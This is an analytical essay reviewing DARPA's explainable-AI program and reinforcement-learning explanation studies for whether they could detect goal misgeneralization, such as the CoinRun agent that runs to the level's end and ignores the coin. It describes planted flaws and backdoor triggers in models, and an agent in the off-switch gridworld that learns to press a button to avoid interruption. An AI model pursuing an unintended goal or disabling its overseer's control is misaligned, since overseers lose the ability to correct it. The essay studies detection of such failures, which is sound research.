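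This probably removed the program's best chance of finding a wrong goal. An evaluator who supplies the training simulator and holds back the test missions can deliberately make the two differ, as the CoinRun researchers did when they moved the coin, and then check which teams' explanations had given users any warning. Teams that choose their own problem and train their own agent have less reason to do this, because they mostly want a working agent to explain.

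The program also scored the design of the teams' user studies. This is a reasonable way to improve experiments on people, which explainability research has often lacked altogether. But a study with a clear hypothesis and careful data collection can still use an agent whose goal nobody has checked.

About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies, according to Turek. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through it by themselves, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These numbers are impressive for the field. They make the program's findings about users more credible, but not its findings about agents in the same way, because adding participants can't reveal a goal that none of the test situations brings out.

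Turek's main conclusions from the studies were therefore about users. They preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and could hinder it by taking too much effort to interpret. More relevant to goal misgeneralization is the conclusion that explanations were more helpful when the AI was incorrect, and particularly valuable for edge cases. A level with the coin in an unexpected place is an edge case, so this is some evidence for the charitable view that the program dealt with the problem under other names. But to know that an AI is incorrect, researchers need a case where it has made a mistake or is about to, and an agent with a misgeneralized goal may make no mistakes until it is deployed.

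Another conclusion was that users' trust rose significantly when they could give a system advice as well as receive explanations from it. Turek presented this as a success, and in his slides' example of a self-driving car, the advice also improved safety. But the program's aim was appropriate trust, which for some agents means less trust. The slides also include a project on "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger. People using an explanation tool found deliberately planted flaws in them. This is closer to the right kind of test than most of what the program measured, although a planted trigger isn't a goal.

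The program's leaders don't seem to have been worried about machines turning on their operators. DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of its software toolkit. In the later retrospective, Gunning and his colleagues wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had become "a distant curiosity". That attitude may help to explain why the framework covered how a user would intervene but not how an agent might respond. The attitude is reasonable toward science fiction, but a wrong goal can be as ordinary as reaching the end of a level, as it was for the CoinRun agent.

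The program's final product was a library of software for building explainable systems. In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), whose staff are about as close as anyone to the test operator DARPA imagined, posted a summary of the program. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022) gave almost the same aims as in 2016: models that are more explainable but still perform well, and a range of design options for future developers.

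### Six words in six documents

Counting words is a cruder way to check what DARPA had in mind. Anyone writing about goal misgeneralization, or about an agent that gains by removing its overseer, would probably use at least one of the words "goal", "objective", "reward", "unintended", "override" and "shutdown". The table shows how often each word, including its plural, occurs in the full text of six documents: the call for proposals, the proposers' day slides, the program update of November 2017, the program's web page (DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*), Gunning and Aha's article, and Turek's slides. The search doesn't cover the retrospective or the teams' own papers.

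| Document | goal | objective | reward | unintended | override | shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals, 2016 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposers' day slides, 2016 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program update, 2017 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program web page | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gunning and Aha, 2019 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turek, 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **4** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

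In its call for proposals, DARPA asked teams to train agents by reinforcement learning, but the word "reward" does not appear in the 52-page document. Nearly all of its 20 uses of "goal", and all four uses of "objective", refer to the goals of the program, a team or a proposal.

These counts miss any words in the call's figures, which are images, although the slides from the following day include a text version of the evaluation framework. DARPA also used other words for some of the same concerns. "Intervene" is close in meaning to "override", and a "mistake" can be unintended. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that DARPA ignored human control, but better evidence that it didn't think of a trained agent as having its own goal, which might differ from the one its designers intended.

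Ignorance of the idea can't be the whole explanation. One of the seven uses of "goal" in Gunning and Aha's article is in the biography of Aha, who led the program's evaluation team. It lists "goal reasoning" among his interests, a field in which researchers build agents that choose and revise their own goals.

Only one sentence in the six documents is plainly about what an AI system is trying to achieve. It describes a team at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) that was building explanations for a simulated drone and thought they should convey what information the system uses, whether it understands how things work, "and its goals". The word "reward" appears once, in connection with the team at Oregon State, which let programmers label the types of reward in an agent's environment so that explanations could refer to them. Both teams worked only on autonomy.

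## Experiments on agents that succeed for the wrong reasons

Oregon State's team came closer than any other in the XAI program to testing for goal misgeneralization. The team trained game-playing agents with a hidden flaw, checked that they played about as well as sound agents, and asked people to tell the two apart with and without an explanation. DARPA helped fund this work, and the team's main papers on Atari agents and on reviewing lost games all acknowledge the same award, N66001-17-2-4030. The experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are tiny by current standards, so they are better evidence of what the program did than of what explanation tools can do now.

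### Flaws that researchers planted

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) deliberately built a flaw into a model to test whether saliency maps could expose agents that earn high rewards "for the wrong reasons".

To make the maps, they blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how much the agent's preferences among its actions changed. For a screen image I and a position (i, j), the altered image is

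I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole image, M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades to zero around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is the original image with a soft smudge at (i, j). The saliency of that position is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of raw scores that the network gives its possible actions, before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are 2, 0 and 1. If smudging the ball changes them to 1, 0 and 2, the saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If smudging an empty corner changes nothing, the saliency there is 0. The researchers repeated this every five pixels to build up a heat map.

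They then added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. For one set of agents, the pixels encoded the move a strong expert agent would most probably make. For a control set, the pixels were random. The researchers trained both sets to copy the expert, and all the agents scored at least as well as humans. The researchers couldn't tell which agents were reading the hints by watching them play, but the saliency maps made it obvious in all three games.

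Thirty-one students then watched a flawed agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without the maps and then with them. Each time, they were asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The video alone misled 15 students into choosing the flawed agent, while 11 (35.5%) chose the control agent. After seeing the maps, 18 (58.1%) chose the control agent, and about two-thirds of the students realized that the flawed agent mainly used the hint pixels. But no comparison group watched the videos twice without maps, so some of the improvement may have come from watching a second time.

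It's debatable whether the hint-reading agent has a wrong goal. Without the hints, it would probably play badly, which is a loss of skill. But if the hints came from a player who was trying to lose, an agent that had learned to follow hints might lose skillfully, like the agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment that followed a bad guide around the colored spheres. This would be goal misgeneralization. Greydanus and colleagues didn't report changing the hints after training, so we don't know which kind of failure their agent would show.

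Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, planted a subtler flaw. They wanted a tool for "acceptance testing", in which an end user examines an agent before it goes into service. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) had already described this aim in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Such testing is very close to the job of DARPA's test operator.

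The researchers trained a flawed agent to play Space Invaders without seeing its own ship. They chose this flaw after trying several others that didn't work. An agent that couldn't see half the screen obviously played only in the other half. One that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Removing the barriers from view made no difference because the agent learned where they were, and an agent that couldn't see the enemies never learned to play well. The agent that couldn't see its ship needed 160 million steps of training, compared with 50 million for the normal one, but it reached almost the same average score, and people couldn't spot the problem by watching it play.

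The explanations were counterfactual states, which are counterfactual explanations in the form of game images. To produce one, the method starts from the 256 numbers into which the agent's network condenses the screen. A second network maps those numbers into a smoother space, where small moves still correspond to plausible situations. From the point z₀ that represents the current screen, the method searches for a point z that minimizes

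‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′ | z))

where p(a′ | z) is the probability that the agent would take some other action a′. The first term keeps z close to the real situation, and the second term falls as a′ becomes more likely. An image generator then draws a screen to match the new action probabilities. It works from a description of the original screen that leaves out, as far as possible, anything related to the agent's choice of action, so whatever changes in the picture should be something that matters to that choice. In the images generated for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, because its position had no effect on what the agent did.

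Sixty people who weren't machine-learning experts took part in the main study. Half saw the generated images, and half saw a simpler kind of counterfactual. This was a similar screen, taken from 25 million recorded frames, on which the agent had acted differently. Everyone watched a video of each agent winning, guessed which one was malfunctioning, worked through 20 explanations and guessed again.

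With the generated images, correct identification rose from 57% to 90%. The share of people who realized that the agent couldn't see its ship rose from zero to 60%, while guessing would get both answers right 12.5% of the time. With the recorded screens, correct identification fell from 63% to 47%, and only 17% diagnosed the flaw. Olson and colleagues concluded that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation". The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and it mostly reflects people becoming unsure. Nine blamed the wrong agent both before and after, while the number who couldn't tell rose from two to seven. The recorded screens were real, but they often differed from the original in many ways at once, and in some the ship had moved, which hid the flaw.

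When generating images for the flawed agent, the researchers doubled the usual value of a setting that controls how much the picture changes, because they wanted the changes to be easy to see. The 90% figure therefore comes from favorable conditions. This doesn't invalidate the result, because a tester could adjust the setting for every agent without knowing which was flawed.

A bigger problem, for present purposes, is that the flaw was in what the agent could see. As far as anyone could tell, it was trying to score points just as the normal agent was. The method also explains single actions, and Olson and colleagues left the long-term effects of following a policy for future work. That is a serious gap for anyone looking for a goal, which usually becomes apparent only over a series of actions. (Reward decomposition, which Oregon State researchers also worked on, is more promising in this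 respect because it names what the agent expects to gain.)

### Flaws that nobody planted

Real agents don't come with planted flaws, so it's also worth asking what the program's researchers found when they weren't sure anything was wrong.

Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. Watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But saliency maps suggested that while it lined up the shot, the agent responded to little except its own paddle, and hardly at all to the ball. Because the opponent and ball moved in a completely predictable way, a memorized series of moves was enough. The researchers inferred that the agent had overfit to that opponent, though they didn't test it against another one. Atrey, Clary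 and Jensen later found that people can draw wrong conclusions from saliency maps alone.

In the maps for Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents never reached human level, some partly trained agents seemed to be tracking the corridors that Pac-Man had cleared and ignoring both Pac-Man and the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the game's rewards, and they noticed that the agent received a reward of zero for being caught by a ghost. A player who is caught still loses the chance to earn more points, so the reward function wasn't exactly wrong, but it was apparently too sparse for the agent to learn to avoid ghosts.

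This is the program's best example of an explanation helping people find a flaw in the reward function, and the flaw resembles the missing penalty in Hamilton's story. Such an explanation would help less with goal misgeneralization, where the reward function is fine. The Ms. Pac-Man agents also played visibly badly, so the researchers already had a reason to investigate.

Another XAI team had no such warning. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe an agent they trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level. It would approach an enemy and turn down a side street at the last moment, which looked like skillful dodging. The team hoped to generate explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise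 have kept going," but the explanations made no sense. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

The researchers tested the agent by changing the game: they removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other places. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when the new version was no harder. It had memorized good moves for situations it often encountered. The researchers compared it to an actor who can only explain storming out of a room by saying that the script told him to.

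In some ways this is better evidence than the planted flaws. The problem arose on its own in an agent that looked competent, and the researchers found it with intervention tests. The explanation tool helped only because its failure made them suspicious. But an agent whose score collapses has lost its skill, so this isn't goal misgeneralization either, and if anything the agent had less of a goal than its designers thought.

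The same team later tested several learning algorithms in other games, including CoinRun. After training on 10,000 variants of the game, PPO2 succeeded on 90% of new variants, and DQN, the algorithm behind the Amidar agent, succeeded on 80%. Druce and colleagues took this to mean that PPO2 had learned more general behavior, but an agent that had only learned to go right would also pass this test. Druce and colleagues published these results in 2021, the same year that Langosco and colleagues released their experiment with the moved coin. So an XAI team was already using CoinRun and changing environments to see what agents would do, but it doesn't mention moving the coin.

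### Reviewing a lost game

Oregon State's other line of work took up DARPA's idea of an after-action review. Mai, Khanna and colleagues, in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted the US Army's procedure to judge AI agents. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues developed the method further in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. They worried that without a set procedure, people might judge the same agent differently just because they used different methods.

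In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the method on 65 people who had played strategy games but had never studied AI. The participants watched an agent lose a simplified game of StarCraft 2, in which each side sends troops down two lanes to attack the other's bases. The agent chose its moves by looking ahead with three neural networks. One picked out promising actions, another predicted what would happen after each pair of moves, and the third estimated who would win from there. A diagram showed participants five of the agent's 20 candidate moves and their predicted consequences.

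The researchers had searched the agent's predictions for impossible statements and selected ten bugs, exaggerating some so that people could see them. In one, the agent predicted that a base's health would increase, which the rules don't allow. In another, it expected a building to produce two soldiers in a round when it could produce only one. All the participants saw the same diagrams. The after-action group also had to say what the agent had done, why, and what they would change, and to finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

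The after-action group found 23% of the bugs on average, compared with 8% for the others. Precision, the share of reported problems that were among the ten bugs, was 18% for the after-action group and 12% for the others. Alan Fern, who led the team, said in Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* that the size of the difference "surprised us a bit" and that good visualization tools are only part of what people need.

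This is useful evidence about how to review an agent, but both groups had the explanation, so the experiment didn't measure how much the explanation contributed. Even the better group missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, although the researchers had told all the participants that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems.

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five experts (three of an agent's software developers and two of its designers) examined diagrams from 13 games the agent had lost. They also found that it predicted a damaged base would recover. Starting with defeats is a sensible way to find faulty predictions, but an agent with a misgeneralized goal may have no defeats.

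### Who supplied the goal

A more basic limitation of the review method is that it takes the agent's objective as given. In the second of its seven steps, a facilitator explains the objective to the people who will judge the agent, who then compare what it did with what was supposed to happen. This is reasonable for the StarCraft agent, because its designers largely built in the goal by making it rank moves by their predicted chance of winning. With the CoinRun agent, the facilitator would say that the objective was to get the coin, and everyone would assume that the agent was pursuing the coin, which is the assumption that most needed checking.

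*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a later tool with much the same weakness. A person watches a recorded mission and asks a language model about what the agents did. The paper's example is an agent that keeps chopping wood after its human partner has enough to build the house. That could well be a sign of a misgeneralized goal, since Shah and colleagues' agent kept collecting shields it no longer needed. But the language model works from a document written before the mission, which normally describes the mission's purpose and how each agent makes decisions. If that document is wrong about the agent's goal, the model's answers are likely to be wrong too.

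The team at PARC had said that explanations should convey a drone's goals, but ended up studying its abilities. In *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021), simulated drones deliver supplies to units in the mountains, and users decide which of two AI-controlled drones is better for each mission. The system, COGLE, was part of the XAI program, according to *COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation)*, a page on Stefik's website. Its explanations cover what each drone does on the mission, where the risks are on the map, and why one drone does better.

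The "why" explanations are the most interesting because the team worked out each drone's competencies by running experiments on counterfactual cases. This resembles making the wall permeable in CoinRun, except that PARC was testing what the drones could do and took the mission's goals as given. Explanations shown after each decision only slightly affected users' ability to choose the better drone themselves, and Stefik and colleagues came to think that showing them before the decision would be more useful. The same web page lists an unpublished 2020 talk, co-presented by Stefik, on partnering with autonomous systems "to Reduce Unintended Behaviors", so at least one person in the group was thinking about wider problems.

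Judging by its title, *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a study led by researchers at UCLA, seems the most relevant of all. It begins with Norbert Wiener's warning about machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", and the need to be sure that their purpose is the one we want. The paper came out the year after the XAI program ended, and it's less certain that DARPA paid for it.

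Participants played a commander whose three robot scouts had to cross an unknown map. The mission had four goals: saving time, investigating possible bombs, exploring, and collecting resources. The experimenters told each commander how to prioritize these goals, such as by putting most of the weight on time, but didn't tell the scouts. The scouts started by weighting all four equally, then proposed routes and updated their weights based on which routes the commander accepted or rejected.

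So the scouts were inferring the human's goals, which the experimenters had assigned. Participants also had to estimate the scouts' current priorities, but these were the scouts' best guess at what the human wanted. The software stored them as four percentages and could report them directly, for instance that a scout was prioritizing saving time over exploring. Reinforcement learning hadn't given the scouts some other goal that needed uncovering. The CoinRun agent has no such list of percentages to read out.

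Even so, this is the only one of the studies that asked people what a machine was pursuing and graded their answers. A third of the 135 participants saw only the proposed routes, a third also saw brief explanations, and a third saw full ones. People who saw only the routes were no better at judging the scouts' priorities at the end of the game than at the beginning. Both groups that saw explanations improved, and the full explanations worked best. Since the scouts began with the wrong priorities for almost any mission, this is evidence that an accurate explanation can help people notice what a machine is pursuing when its behavior alone doesn't make that clear.

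Yuan and colleagues also found no significant difference in trust between the groups. They suggest this may be because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. An evaluator relying on DARPA's trust measure could therefore have missed the improvement in people's understanding of the scouts' goals.

### Judging the studies by the four criteria

None of these studies meets all four criteria for addressing goal misgeneralization, and those that do best on one criterion tend to do badly on another.

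| Study | Named the failure? | Built an agent with a wrong goal? | Measured whether explanations expose it? | Agent could remove an overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | Partly, as high rewards for the wrong reasons | No, a misleading cue | Yes, for the cue | No |
| Olson and colleagues | No | No, a blind spot | Yes, for the blind spot | No |
| Druce and colleagues | No, brittleness | No, memorized moves | No, intervention tests exposed the flaw | No |
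| Khanna and colleagues | No | No, faulty predictions | No, both groups had explanations | No |
| Stefik and colleagues | No | No, differing abilities | No, users chose the better drone | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Partly, as misaligned values | Partly, wrong priorities at the start | Yes | No |

The "yes" answers in the third column deserve less weight because the experimenters gave participants hints about what to look for. Olson and colleagues told people that one of two agents had a faulty sensor and listed four things it might not see. Greydanus and colleagues gave students a flawed agent and a sound one to compare. Yuan and colleagues gave participants a list of the four goals a scout could have. A test operator normally has only one agent, with no sound version to compare it with and no assurance that anything is wrong.

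This matters more when flawed agents are rare. Suppose one agent in 100 is flawed, and testers using an explanation flag 90% of the flawed agents and 7% of the sound ones. Those percentages are the shares of Olson's participants who blamed the right and wrong agents, so they are only a rough guide to judging agents one at a time. Out of 10,000 agents, the testers would flag 90 flawed ones and 693 sound ones, so only about one flagged agent in nine would be flawed. The low precision in the after-action-review study suggests that false alarms are also a problem in practice, although some of the reported problems may have been real but missing from the researchers' list.

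Still, Olson and colleagues could have turned their design into a test for goal misgeneralization by changing only the agents. The flawed agent could have been a CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the far right, and the sound one an agent trained with coins in random places. The two would probably look much alike on ordinary levels. People could then have used the explanations to judge which agent was going for the coin. The technology of 2021 was sufficient for this test, but someone had to consider that an agent's goal could be wrong.

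The last column is the same in every row, even though humans could overrule some of these agents. The commander could reject a scout's route, and in a StarCraft experiment by Druce and colleagues, players could choose whether to hand over some of their troops to an AI. But the scouts could not block the commander's feedback, and the AI could not keep the troops. Explanations in these experiments could never have revealed an agent's plan to escape control, because the agents had no way to escape it.

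Such an agent already existed in Leike and colleagues' off-switch gridworld, where A2C had learned to press the button. Oregon State's Atari agents used A3C, a close variant of A2C. The Oregon State team could have trained a similar agent and asked people whether a saliency map or a counterfactual image helped them see why it detoured to the button, but no one in the program seems to have tried this.

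## Can post-hoc explanations tell one learned goal from another?

Two CoinRun agents, only one of which was going for the coin, would behave much the same on ordinary levels. If a DARPA team had asked people to identify that agent, an explanation could have helped only if it drew on something that differed between the two.

### The underdetermination argument

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game, define goal misgeneralization in a way that makes the difficulty precise. Let R be the intended reward function and R′ some other one, and let π^R and π^R′ be policies that maximize them. E is the set of training environments, and E′ is a set of new ones. An agent with policy π has misgeneralized its goal if there is an R′ for which

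In E: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

In E′: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ ≉ π^R

In CoinRun, R rewards getting the coin, R′ rewards reaching the right end of the level, and the two come apart only in E′.

Suppose a method computes its explanation entirely from a record of what the agent saw and did in training. If an agent that had learned R and an agent that had learned R′ played the same levels in the same way, they would leave identical records, so the method would produce the same explanation for both. If that explanation named one of the two goals, it would be wrong about one of the agents. A better analysis of the record or more ordinary levels wouldn't help, because the record doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two goals apart.

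The argument assumes that the two agents behave identically. Real agents only come close, which is why the signs are ≈. An agent whose goal is the coin might time its last jump slightly differently, for example, but an investigator would have to know what that clue meant. The argument also fails if the record includes levels where the two goals require different moves, because an investigator then only has to find the evidence in the record. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls these "distinguishing" levels.

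Researchers who try to infer a reward function from behavior have a similar problem, and Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from their field. Observers can never tell some reward functions apart by behavior, such as one that doubles every reward in another. This is harmless, since the agent acts the same way whichever it has learned. Other reward functions look alike only because the observer hasn't seen the agent in a situation where they would lead to different actions. CoinRun is an example of the second kind, and the remedy is to find such a situation.

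### What each kind of explanation draws on

A method can avoid this argument by testing how the agent responds to altered inputs or by examining the network's internals. Two networks can choose the same moves in every training level but compute them differently, so either approach might tell them apart. The table classifies the main methods, assuming the investigator has only ordinary training levels.

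| Method | What it draws on | Can it separate two goals that match in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary made of clips | Behavior | No |
| Surrogate model fitted to the agent's choices | Behavior | No |
| Verbal rationale written from observed actions | Behavior | No |
| Counterfactual picked from recorded frames | Behavior | No |
| Saliency map made by blurring or masking | Responses to altered images | Only if the alteration affects a feature that separates them |
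| Saliency map made from gradients | Responses to tiny changes in each pixel | Only if the difference shows up close to an ordinary image |
| Counterfactual generated from the network's internals | Internals | Only if the generator can depict a situation that separates them |
| Reward decomposition | Learned predictions of named rewards | Only if the designers named both goals |

A surrogate model can predict what the agent would do with the coin in the middle of the level, but the prediction would reflect how the researchers fitted the surrogate, so it does not clearly belong in the lower half. A decision tree can reproduce the agent's ordinary moves equally well using the distance to the coin or the distance to the wall, much as a model of COMPAS could use race or criminal history.

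Reward decomposition has a different problem in CoinRun. The game rewards only collecting the coin, so the explanation would have a single part labeled "coin" whichever goal the agent had learned.

The methods in the lower half can separate the two agents only along features that a person or procedure varies. In the XAI program, Druce and colleagues built a separate causal model of their agent's choices and deliberately limited its inputs to variables that would make sense in an explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes a similar limitation in a method that explains chains of cause and effect using a hand-built causal model. If the people building such a model leave out the distance to the end wall, its explanations will not mention that distance.

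Even with the right variables, someone has to choose which counterfactual to report. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with flowers that died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had, but people consider only the gardener relevant. For an agent with a misgeneralized goal, the counterfactual that seems irrelevant may be the important one. Few people would think to ask what the CoinRun agent would do if the coin were behind it, because the coin was never behind it in training.

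### Saliency maps in Breakout and Amidar

Saliency maps do test altered inputs, so the underdetermination argument doesn't rule them out. The evidence against relying on them comes from *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, in which Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked how researchers had used the maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behavior. Only three came with any additional evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.

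Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by changing the game and checking whether the maps changed as the explanation predicted. The first was a well-known claim about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents seem to learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and a saliency map does highlight the tunnel. If the agent recognizes tunnels, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. The highlighting faded when the researchers shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. It also failed to follow the tunnel when they moved the ball and paddle along with the bricks. The agent was apparently responding to something about that part of the screen.

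"It aims at tunnels" was too general a description of what the agent had learned, even though this test is a little strict. An agent could recognize tunnels everywhere but value them more in some places.

The second test used Amidar, the game in which Druce and colleagues' agent had memorized its moves. The maps for Atrey and colleagues' agent often highlighted the on-screen score as strongly as the player's character. That could mean the agent had learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it was using the score to look up its next move in a memorized sequence. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every so often, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times.

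The agent earned different amounts of reward in every version, usually because it died early, but the highlighting on the score followed nearly the same pattern as in the normal game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one correlation was statistically significant. So the saliency map showed that the score mattered, but an investigator couldn't have used it to work out how the agent used the score or what would happen if the score changed.

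The third test is the most relevant to goals. Enemies close to the player seemed to be highlighted more, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. But when the researchers measured this over 1,000 frames, they found little relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving enemies closer or farther away barely changed it.

One problem is that blurring a patch of the screen creates an image the game would never produce, so the network's response to it may not mean much. Atrey and colleagues prefer to change the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen. This is an intervention test, as is moving the coin.

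It isn't clear whether the XAI program paid for this study. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge a US Air Force contract, FA8750-17-C-0120. They worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which was part of the XAI team led by Charles River Analytics, and Jensen also co-wrote that team's paper on its Amidar agent. But that paper lists a different contract, ending in 0118. The team knew about the criticism, because its paper cites the study.

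### What attribution showed in CoinRun

CoinRun is a rare case in which an explanation was published before anyone knew the agent had learned the wrong goal. A detailed 2020 analysis of an agent trained on ordinary levels used attribution to trace how objects on the screen affected the agent's value function, which estimates the reward still to come. One feature inside the network appeared to detect coins, and coins raised the estimate. A reader would naturally have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the coin.

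The researchers were careful by the standards of the field, and checked some of their findings by editing the network. When they made the agent partly blind to buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other abilities stayed about the same.

The following year, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) put the same published agent into levels where the coin was placed at random. It generally ran past the coin, as their own agent did.

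jbkjr and Langosco also applied the earlier study's tools to these new levels. The coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. Several features now responded to coins, but some of them also responded to buzzsaws or colored ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. They got a clearer answer by following the value estimate through one episode. It rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it saw the coin.

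Jacob Hilton, commenting on the post, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised some problems with the comparison. The new levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, so they were less familiar to the agent than the researchers had realized. The tool also illustrates each feature with the images that activate it most, so a feature that gives coins only a little weight could look like a coin detector.

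In their later paper, Langosco and colleagues checked the value function more directly by comparing its output for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimated value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

But even a perfect account of the value function would have given the wrong goal. The value function belongs to the agent's critic, which estimates the value of each situation and helps train the actor, the part that chooses the moves. In the experiment with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it. The critic had learned something like "get to the wall", while the actor had learned "go right".

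The 2020 study's attribution maps alone could not have predicted the failure, because they were compatible with an agent that had learned to get the coin and with one that had learned only to reach the end of the level. On ordinary levels, a coin is also a sign that the end is near, so the second agent's value function could still rise when a coin appears.

The researchers could have tested whether the agent was pursuing the coin or just going right, though. They could have erased the coin from some images and checked the value estimate, as Langosco and colleagues did later. Or they could have made the agent blind to coins, as they had done with buzzsaws. If the agent was just going right, it would still have finished its levels as usual, strongly hinting that it didn't need the coin. But because the map highlighted the coin, they had little reason to doubt that the agent was pursuing it.

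The same researchers suggested that a network develops features people can interpret only where its training was varied enough, though they considered this hypothesis highly unproven. Their agent's features were much harder to interpret when they trained it on just 100 levels. Goal misgeneralization happens where training didn't vary, as with the position of the coin, so if the hypothesis is true, the features that matter most might be the hardest to interpret.

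### Asking people what an agent is after

Explanations might work better when people are told to look for a goal. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward function. One earned the game's normal points, which are highest for eating ghosts while they are blue and vulnerable. Another earned points only for eating power pills. The third earned a point for every step it survived.

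Participants saw five screens for each agent, along with the action it took. Some also saw a counterfactual image for each screen, showing a similar situation in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently. They then picked up to two objects from a list of six that they thought were most important to the agent's strategy. They scored a point if they chose the right object and no wrong ones. (Pac-Man himself didn't count either way, because all the agents needed to know where he was.)

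The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8 out of 3 points. Picking one of the five other objects at random would have averaged 0.6, so they learned very little from watching. The 28 people who saw images made with Olson and colleagues' older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw images made with Huber and colleagues' new method averaged 1.65.

This is encouraging evidence that an explanation can help people work out what an agent is pursuing. It may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers excluded some participants for reasons that included never looking at the explanations. Of the 30 people recruited for each group, they excluded seven from the group that did best and none from the group without explanations.

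Knowing the goal didn't help people choose between agents, however. Neither set of counterfactuals significantly helped them pick which of two agents would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice requires knowing the game as well as the agent. For example, people tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can score more by eating blue ghosts. DARPA's test operator would face the same problem, since a correct statement of a drone's goal is useful only if the operator can work out what the drone would do to pursue it.

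Huber and colleagues also compared their result with two earlier studies that used similar tasks. In those studies, participants with saliency maps got 37% of the possible points, no better than participants without them, and participants with reward decomposition got 60%. Huber and colleagues put their own figure at 50%. The ranking is only rough because the experiments differed. Reward decomposition also has an obvious advantage when the agents' goals match the named rewards, and a misgeneralized goal does not match them.

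The Ms. Pac-Man agents had different goals because they had different reward functions, and they behaved differently in ordinary play. Two CoinRun agents that behave alike would be a much harder test, and Huber and colleagues' method would fail it if trained only on ordinary levels. The method trains an image generator on recorded screens, each labeled with the action the agent took, and uses nothing from inside the agent, so two agents that act alike would give it the same data. Its training also penalizes images that don't look like real screens from the game, so the generator would be unlikely to draw a coin where none appeared in the recorded screens.

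Olson and colleagues' method uses the agent's internals and could in principle produce different images for the two agents, but its images were less accurate. When Huber and colleagues fed them to the Ms. Pac-Man agents, the agents took the intended action only 20% to 28% of the time, compared with 46% to 59% for images from the new method.

### Cues that nobody suspects

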